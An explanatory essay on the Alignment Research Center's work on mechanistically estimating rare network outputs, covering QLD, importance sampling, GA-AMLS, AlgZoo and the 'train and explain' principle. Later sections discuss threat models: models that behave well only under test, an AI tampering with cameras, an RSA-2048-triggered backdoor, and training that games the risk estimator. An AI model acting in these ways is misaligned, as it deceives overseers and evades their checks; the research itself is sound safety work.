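A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) considers models that always output the highest-scoring token. The task is to estimate the probability that a random input makes the model output one particular token.

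Wu and Hilton used three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They tested eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal characters, Spanish text fragments and pieces of Python code ending in a colon. They drew the tokens of each input independently, so the inputs were mostly gibberish. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion). They then picked up to 256 target tokens for each model and kind of input, all with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

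Each estimation method could run the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. Even a token with probability 10⁻⁵ would appear 0.66 times on average in that many runs, so ordinary sampling usually gives an estimate of 0. Rare outputs can still matter, because a widely used model handles far more inputs than anyone can test, and an attacker may search for inputs that produce bad outputs.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

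Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is the method that relies on an independence assumption. A logit is a token's score. QLD has five steps.

1. Run the model on n random inputs. Each time, record the activations, which here are the 512 numbers that the model's last matrix multiplication turns into scores.
2. Whiten the activations. This means shifting, rescaling and mixing the 512 coordinates so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
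3. Find the shortest whitened vector that gives the target token the highest score. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely way to produce the target.
4. Split each whitened vector into a part a that lies along this direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b. The estimate is the share of these n² synthetic vectors for which the target token gets the highest score.

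With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations of a and b, so an event with probability 10⁻⁹ should turn up about four times. For any given b, the values of a that put the target token first form a single interval, so a computer can sort the a's and count how many fall inside it instead of checking every combination.

The extra combinations help only if both parts contribute to the result. If the model outputs the target token exactly when a exceeds 10, pairing each a with more values of b adds no information. If the two parts are independent Gaussians and contribute equally, the number of samples needed falls to roughly its square root. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, that is about 30,000 samples instead of a billion. Step 3 looks for an especially important direction because a has only one dimension and b has 511, so b would otherwise usually have much more influence.

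### Uncorrelated but dependent variables

Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but step 5 requires them to be independent. If the activations were jointly Gaussian, being uncorrelated would make them independent. Otherwise they can still be dependent, and the dependence can be strongest in the tails.

Suppose that a is +10 with probability 1/1,000, −10 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise 0, and that b has the same distribution. The model outputs the target token only when both are +10. Here are three ways a and b could be related. The average of ab is 0 in each, so a and b are uncorrelated.

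| Relation between a and b | True probability of the target | Estimate from recombining |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Nonzero at the same times, with independent signs | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in a million |
| Never nonzero at the same time | 0 | 1 in a million |

In the second case, the variables are nonzero together with probability 1/500, and both are then positive a quarter of the time. The true probability is therefore 1/2,000, and the estimate is 500 times too low. In the third case, the estimate is too high because it counts combinations that never occur. With 65,536 samples, each list contains about 66 values of +10, so step 5 produces about 4,300 successful pairs in all three cases. Taking more samples would only bring the estimate closer to one in a million.

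### Results of the first test

Wu and Hilton compared QLD with importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target token more common, then corrects for the change. If the alteration makes an input 1,000 times more likely and that input produces the target token, it counts as only 1/1,000 of a success. One version changes the token probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that together make the target more likely.

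They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table gives the averages over the eight kinds of input.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
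| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models. QLD beat a constant guess, but its advantage shrank as the models got deeper.

When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its results improved at first and then levelled off, still worse than importance sampling's. An uneven contribution from the two parts would matter less with more samples, so they concluded that the independence assumption was the problem.

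The Gaussian fit treats the gap between the target token's score and the highest score as Gaussian and extrapolates into the tail. It was hardly better than a constant guess, even though Wu and Hilton fitted four constants in its formula to the true probabilities. Cumulant propagation had earlier extrapolated successfully to rare events in networks with random weights, but the two tests are not quite comparable. The earlier test used a single weighted sum, whereas this one involved the highest of 48,262 scores, which need not be Gaussian even if each score is.

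Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling requires finding inputs that produce the rare output, which isn't always possible in practice. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular 256-bit hash is infeasible, but treating the hash function as random immediately gives that hash a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

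### The 2026 retest

In the first test, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, because a single estimate of 0 would have made a method's average score infinite. They used a formula with three constants, fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. This can hide a consistent bias. If a method's estimates were always 1,000 times too high, the formula could divide them by 1,000 and make the method look perfect. In practice, nobody would know the true probabilities needed for the fit.

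*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test with the same models and inputs but scored the unadjusted estimates, using a family of penalties that stay finite when an estimate is 0. It also corrected an error in the public code for QLD. QLD then scored better on average than both versions of importance sampling, which often found no successful input and so gave an estimate of 0.

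QLD's unadjusted estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to heavy-tailed activations, which take extreme values much more often than Gaussian ones. Earlier studies had found that a few activation coordinates in language models have far larger values than the rest, and whitening does not necessarily remove this effect. After whitening, values in different directions are uncorrelated, but their extremes can still be dependent.

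This explanation is plausible, but Parulekar and Liu did not test it separately from other possible causes. Heavy tails alone cannot explain why the estimates were too high. In the example with values of +10 and −10, a and b have the same tails in all three cases, but the estimate can be too high, too low or exactly right, depending on whether the extreme values occur together.

The input tokens were independent, so the dependence must come from the network, which computes both a and b from the same tokens.

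### Replacing recombination with many small steps

Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, divides one rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors and measures how far the target token's score is from being the highest. It keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies around at random without letting them fall below the level already reached. It then repeats the procedure and estimates the probability as the product of the shares kept in each round. About 23 rounds are enough to reach the rarest target tokens, since 0.4²³ is a little less than 10⁻⁹.

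These shares can be multiplied without assuming independence, because each is a probability given that the previous level was reached. But the random moves require a model of which activations are likely, and for this GA-AMLS assumes that the 512 whitened coordinates are independent, each with a Student t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavy tails, so a variable drawn from it exceeds 5.9 about once in 1,000 draws, compared with about twice in a billion for a standard Gaussian variable.

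Replacing the t-distribution with a Gaussian had a large effect on the estimates for hexadecimal inputs. Parulekar and Liu tried several distributions on 12 target tokens for the two-layer model with these inputs and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low.

| Distribution of each coordinate | Share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
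| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

This is direct evidence that a Gaussian approximation can fail badly in the tails of a trained network. But the choice of distribution made little difference for the other two kinds of input tested, English words and Python code ending in a colon, so the failure depends on the inputs as well as the network.

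They also tried a t-distribution in which the coordinates tend to be extreme at the same time. The share for hexadecimal inputs fell from 8% to 0%. This suggests that some extreme values occur together, but there were only 12 target tokens, so the change comes from a single estimate.

### How the penalty changes the ranking

Whether GA-AMLS or QLD did better depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. Under Parulekar and Liu's symmetric scoring, the penalty is about 59 for an estimate that is 1,000 times too high or too low. Under their asymmetric scoring, which is nearly the same as Wu and Hilton's formula, the penalty is about 6 for an estimate 1,000 times too high and nearly 1,000 for an estimate 1,000 times too low.

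| Model and penalty | Importance sampling, separate positions | Importance sampling, random walk | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, symmetric | 225 | 456 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| Two layers, symmetric | 443 | 453 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| Four layers, symmetric | 707 | 380 | 47.0 | 27.6 |
| One layer, asymmetric | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Two layers, asymmetric | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
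| Four layers, asymmetric | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Under the symmetric penalty, GA-AMLS was ahead on two models and roughly level on the third. Neither method is accurate in absolute terms. If all errors were equal, QLD's average of 67.3 would correspond to estimates off by a factor of about 1,300, and GA-AMLS's 17.3 to a factor of about 110. The near tie on the two-layer model comes entirely from the hexadecimal inputs, on which GA-AMLS scored 273. On the other seven kinds of input, it averaged 19 against QLD's 52.

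Under the asymmetric penalty, QLD was far ahead on all three models because overestimates are penalized so lightly. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer a method that tends to exaggerate the risk, but QLD does not do so reliably. The penalty for an overestimate is at most about 20, since no target token has a probability below 10⁻⁹ and no estimate can exceed 1. On the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs, however, QLD's average penalty was about 14,600, so some of its estimates must have been far too low.

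The independence assumption harmed estimates most for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu grouped the target tokens by how often each had appeared in the 4.3 billion runs and used the symmetric penalty.

| Model | Appearances | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 5 to 19 | 138.6 | 18.2 |
| One layer | 2,000 or more | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| Two layers | 5 to 19 | 108.0 | 18.5 |
| Two layers | 2,000 or more | 14.9 | 89.2 |
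| Four layers | 5 to 19 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| Four layers | 2,000 or more | 9.9 | 30.7 |

QLD was better for the more common tokens on the two deeper models. The true values for the rarest tokens are uncertain, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a typical error of 48%. This uncertainty is much too small to explain errors by factors of hundreds or thousands.

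GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target token. Because it moves activations directly, it can count activations that no text would produce. QLD's synthetic vectors have the same problem.

Real prompts would add another difficulty because their words are not independent. Alignment Research Center researchers would learn the distribution of inputs from samples but still deduce the network's response from its weights. They accept sampling for the inputs because training may have shaped the weights to look good to people, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. They have spent little time on this problem.

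### AlgZoo and surprise accounting

QLD requires running the network to see what its activations look like, so it is not purely mechanistic. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of trained networks for testing estimates deduced from the weights alone. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest.

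The smallest network that ARC researchers analysed has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong on about 1 in 13,000 inputs. To explain its accuracy, the researchers divided the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. Within each wedge, the network compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second. In four wedges, the answer is right as long as a particular multiplier is the larger of the two. The other two wedges contain the line where the numbers are equal, so the multipliers there must be almost identical for the network to be accurate. They agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, which leaves a sliver of wrong answers covering about 1/(2π · 2¹¹) of the inputs, or 1 in 13,000, as observed.

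ARC measures how complete this explanation is by surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, the luck that remains unexplained. A yes-or-no check that comes out as needed counts as one bit, because it had about a one-half chance of doing so.

| Check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which multiplier is larger in four wedges | 4 bits |
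| Near equality of the multipliers in two wedges, 11 bits each | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

Any surprise left in the accuracy once we know the explanation also counts, but here it is close to zero. If we had no explanation and treated each answer as a fair coin toss, every correct answer would add one bit of surprise, and the total would pass 40 bits after 41 correct answers.

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. Forty bits of selection is plausible for this network, since training probably had to push the multipliers close together to make it so accurate. For a much deeper network, the same calculation would have to check exponentially many regions. The calculation's total surprise would far exceed the information in the weights, so it would not count as an explanation.

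### Thirty-two parameters and 432 parameters

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region was already too cumbersome, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat many regions together. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling. The researchers think they more or less understand this network, though they are less sure than they were about the first. They also used what they had learned to hand-build a network that is right 99.99% of the time.

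They have not managed this for a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They did work out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. Others use the largest number outside a given position, which is the second-largest overall if that position holds the largest. This idea was enough to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade network. They also did not work out how the errors in their approximations add up.

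Before any analysis, the natural estimate of this network's accuracy is 10%, since there are ten positions to choose from. That is right on average for networks with random weights, but it is 85 percentage points too low for this one because it does not account for anything the network has learned. A hundred test runs would give the accuracy to within about 2 points. A partial explanation of the neurons does not improve the estimate until someone can turn it into a number. ARC would regard it as a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection, including this one.

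ARC set the 432-parameter network as an open challenge. A single estimate could be close by luck, so the researchers suggest adding noise to the weights and averaging a method's squared error over many altered networks. Readers who took up the challenge have since described more of the network. Their descriptions include a formula that closely reproduces the activity of four neurons, but rely partly on patterns observed while running the network. The readers have not yet deduced the network's accuracy from its weights.

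It is also unclear in what form an estimator should receive the missing structure. By June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's best guess was some kind of compression. A trained network is very unusual among networks with random weights, but it may be typical of a narrower distribution, which an estimator could start from instead. The game-playing network AlphaZero is an extreme case. It learned without any human games, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce its weights. This description is very short, but using it means repeating the entire training. The estimator might therefore need a series of descriptions, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

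## Networks shaped by training or by an adversary

The theorems about cumulant propagation allow the method to fail badly on rare networks. Training could produce one of these networks, because it searches for weights that perform a task, and a search can find very rare weights.

### What a search does to rare exceptions

Suppose an estimator fails on one object in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The risk is negligible for a single object drawn at random, but a search through 2³⁰ objects will encounter about 2¹⁰ failures, or roughly a thousand. If the search selects for a property unrelated to the failures, the object it selects still has only a one-in-a-million chance of being a failure. If the failures are also unusually good at the task, the search may well select one of them.

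A search can find large errors even when there is no distinct class of exceptions. If the estimator's errors are independent and Gaussian, the largest of 2³⁰ errors will be about six standard deviations. More generally, a search over m yes-or-no choices can reach errors of up to about √(2m ln 2) standard deviations.

In a random network of width 256, the third-order terms for groups of three different neurons have random signs and mostly cancel. If training could set only the signs of the 256 weights leading to one output, it could make the total of these terms up to 19 times its usual size. High-order terms can then matter more than the low-order ones that cumulant propagation tracks. The Alignment Research Center does not expect the method to work even for a network with one hidden layer if its final weights can be arbitrary.

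Training can produce this effect without anyone intending it. The 10% estimate for the 432-parameter AlgZoo network was so far off because training had selected for the structure that the estimate left out.

### Structure and randomness in trained weights

Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. They take the idea from Tao, who has described a similar division in number theory. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) writes a layer's weights as

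W = R + S,

where R is random noise and S is a structured part that acts mainly along a few directions. The paper calls these assumptions modelling devices and does not claim that trained networks really have this form.

Trained language models fit the picture only partly. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. If a large m × n matrix has independent random entries with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, nearly all its singular values lie between

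σ√n · (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n · (1 + √(m/n)),

for m no larger than n. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared this prediction with the weights of three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama. Query matrices, which help determine which tokens a model attends to, had many singular values above the upper limit. Attention-output matrices, which process the results, stayed close to the random prediction.

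The directions outside the predicted range also matched patterns in the models' activity. In one BERT matrix, the overlap was above 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The best match among 768 random directions would be about 0.12.

Some of the learned information was in the smallest singular values, which are easy to mistake for noise. In Pythia, some of the corresponding directions began to match the activity only late in training. Removing small singular values made the models worse at predicting text, and removing them after further training on a specific task did much more damage. An estimator that treated only the directions with the largest singular values as structure would therefore discard some of what the model had learned.

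A matrix with random-looking singular values isn't necessarily random either. Singular values measure only how much the matrix stretches its inputs along certain directions. Those directions can be chosen freely, so two matrices with identical singular values can do entirely different things.

### Recording structure as training adds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid finding all the structure in a finished network. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan for doing this to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, and the existing estimates for random networks are the base case. The missing inductive step is a procedure that updates a string of advice each time training changes the weights. The advice would specify which high-order terms the estimator should track.

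ARC has suggested that the advice could describe a narrower distribution of weights, but it admits in a footnote that this does not quite work as stated. A network might first apply a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The function's output could then contain the useful structure, while the weights themselves looked random.

*Mechanistic Probability Estimation* lists the three settings in which ARC wants to compete with sampling: random problems, worst-case problems with the best possible advice, and trained networks with advice learned during training. For the last of these, ARC has a "train and explain" form of the matching sampling principle. It says that each type of network has an estimator with the following property. For every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that:

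- receives the same random seed as the training algorithm;
- takes at most a constant multiple of the training time;
- writes an explanation with which the estimator, working mechanistically, matches the accuracy of sampling for the same amount of computation, on average over the seeds.

The seed fixes the initial weights and every later random choice, so the explaining algorithm can follow the whole training run. If the algorithm takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

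Sometimes the search over weights is the only explanation for a network's unusual average output. Imagine that each setting of 1,000 bits of weights gives a separate random function, which outputs 0 or 1 on each of 2³⁰ inputs. The average output of a typical function is within about 0.000015 of 1/2. For the most extreme of the 2^1000 functions, the average is off by about 0.00057, purely by chance. An estimator that doesn't account for the selection will guess 1/2. To match the accuracy of 1.7 million random samples, it would have to check about 360 million inputs. The ratio of inputs checked to random samples grows in proportion to the number of bits in the weights.

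An explaining algorithm that followed the search could report that the weights are unlucky and in which direction, but the estimator would have no quick way to verify this. ARC accepts unverified advice because it does not expect the extra checking to be feasible in practice.

So far ARC has reported progress on one trained case, a network with a single very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second layer of weights. The method approximates the network by a polynomial and supplies tables of the polynomial's coefficients as advice. The average output then depends on an infinite sum over combinations of these tables. ARC can approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, but in 2025 it was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme widths.

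### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt that its research programme could succeed. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi's greatest worry concerns facts that a model learns from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in its weights explains those events. An explanation of the model therefore has to include the connection as a brute fact. But if it may also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it gives no protection against a model that behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi saw no principled way to allow the first and exclude the second.

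The opposite mistake is to explain too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned any connection between these facts. A procedure that rewards deeper explanations might end up rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity. It could then need far more compute than training did, and might run out of time before it reached anything relevant to safety.

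Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. It would accept brute facts only about the data, and would prefer simple ones. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple, but the claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Details with no structure would no longer need an explanation, because the estimator would compute them as it got more time to run.

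This is a clearer target, and it removes much of the difficulty of deciding what to explain. It is also more ambitious, because ARC can no longer dismiss a hard-to-explain fact about a network as inexplicable. Christiano acknowledges that ARC must still decide which facts about the data to learn. He proposes learning roughly the facts that the model has learned, through a training process similar to the model's.

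Matolcsi also objected that many everyday explanations refer to goals. For example, we expect food in a shop because competent people have the job of stocking the shelves. Similarly, the explanation for an AI that guards a diamond might be that it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. That would be equally true whether the AI protected the diamond or tampered with the cameras. Christiano agrees that if the AI delegates the work to another AI, ARC's methods can't guarantee the second one's behaviour.

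Cryptographers generally believe that someone could disguise a program, including a neural network, so thoroughly that inspecting the finished version would reveal nothing useful beyond its outputs. ARC therefore considers it necessary to watch training. This is demanding in practice because, as Matolcsi points out, a company may keep building on a model it trained years earlier, and ARC might then have to ask it to start from scratch.

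### Inputs without a formal description

All the estimates for random networks used Gaussian inputs. Nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of messages people send to a chatbot, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would have to learn about it from examples. ARC argues that an estimator could still beat sampling if it were given the general form of the distribution.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0. We want to estimate the probability that an input exceeds 3, which is 0.135%. One method counts how many of the observed inputs exceed 3. Another uses all the inputs to estimate the mean, then calculates the probability from the Gaussian formula. Counting needs about 70 times as many inputs to reach the same accuracy.

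The advantage depends on the distribution being Gaussian. If its tails are heavier, more examples will improve the estimate of the mean but will not correct the formula. Parulekar and Liu's tests on hexadecimal text showed how large such errors can be.

ARC thinks samples of the world's data can be trusted unless someone has deliberately planted misleading data.

### The odds of success

Even if every network has a good explanation, finding it may take too much computation. The riskier of Christiano's two bets in *Returning to ARC* is that finding these explanations is feasible. His main reason for hope is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and usually explained them by hand too. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, now finds far more complicated phenomena, so perhaps it could also find their explanations.

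The analogy is suggestive but weak. Mathematicians choose problems they have some hope of understanding, and they have sometimes taken decades to explain a discovery. ARC needs to explain whatever training produces by the time training ends, using a comparable amount of compute.

In August 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do this for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to make estimates that sampling cannot provide. He thought that if the approach was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of learning this within six to twelve months. Matolcsi put the chance of success at about zero, but reported that his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20%.

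Christiano thinks the work is worth doing at these odds because he sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By his rough calculation, the next few years of ARC's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recalls ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical, and some outsiders doubt that its theory addresses the right thing. One researcher questioned whether independence assumptions are the natural basis for explaining networks. He asked which assumption would describe the random-looking texture of a cat's fur in an image model, and said ARC had not yet offered one.

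A commenter on Christiano's announcement objected that a complete account of the weights would not settle whether an action is aligned with someone's intentions, because that depends on the person, the situation and the consequences. Christiano agrees that an explanation would never contain the claim that a model "is trying to take over". He says it should instead let an estimator predict the result of a definite test, such as whether investigators would find something horribly wrong. He concedes that this could fail if the model took over in a way an investigation would not reveal.

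### When the estimate becomes a training target

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi designed signature schemes specifically to expose the difference between a random oracle and a real function. Ordinary training, by contrast, adjusts a network's weights to do well on examples. If an estimator plays no part in training, weights that make it wrong are not rewarded for doing so. In this respect a trained network resembles ordinary signature schemes, for which the random oracle model has worked well in practice.

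The resemblance is weaker if someone tampers with the network or if the network has learned to look safe. ARC gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. If nobody can factor the number, no test can trigger the behaviour. An estimator that uses the model's weights might still assign the behaviour a probability, and ARC would like to train the model until that probability is very small.

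But with this last step, training can lower the estimated risk either by making the model safer or by moving it into a region where the estimate is too low. Suppose one candidate in 2²⁰ is dangerous but passes because its estimated risk is too low, and one in 2¹⁰ is safe and passes. Among 2³⁰ candidates, about a million safe ones and a thousand dangerous ones pass, so a random choice among those that pass is dangerous about once in a thousand times. If only one candidate in 2³⁰ is safe, the dangerous ones that pass outnumber it by about a thousand to one. The estimator's reliability in a search therefore depends on how common safe candidates are, as well as on its failure rate.

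"Train and explain" does not yet cover this use of the estimate. The principle is that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm, which can be tailored to the training. But when training uses the estimates, the training algorithm also depends on the explaining algorithm, so changing the explaining algorithm changes the training, which may then require yet another explaining algorithm. A single explaining algorithm that worked for all kinds of training would avoid this circularity, but the principle does not guarantee that one exists. The attack on Fiat–Shamir exploited a similar circularity between a program and the hash function applied to it.

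Another commenter asked Christiano why a model that games its tests would not learn to game the explanations too. He replied that two models can behave identically on every training example, so no score based on that behaviour can distinguish them. A score based on their mechanisms could show that one of them would behave differently elsewhere. This is a good reason to want such a score, but the score would have to remain accurate as training optimizes the model. Christiano said that ARC would have to check its methods against a model that was trying to get a good score for its own purposes.

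Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 with four hidden layers, using gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate of the error. This worked well, although it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the weights moved away from their random starting point. The smaller network only had to imitate the larger one, so the experiment did not test whether training would exploit an estimate that missed a rare danger.
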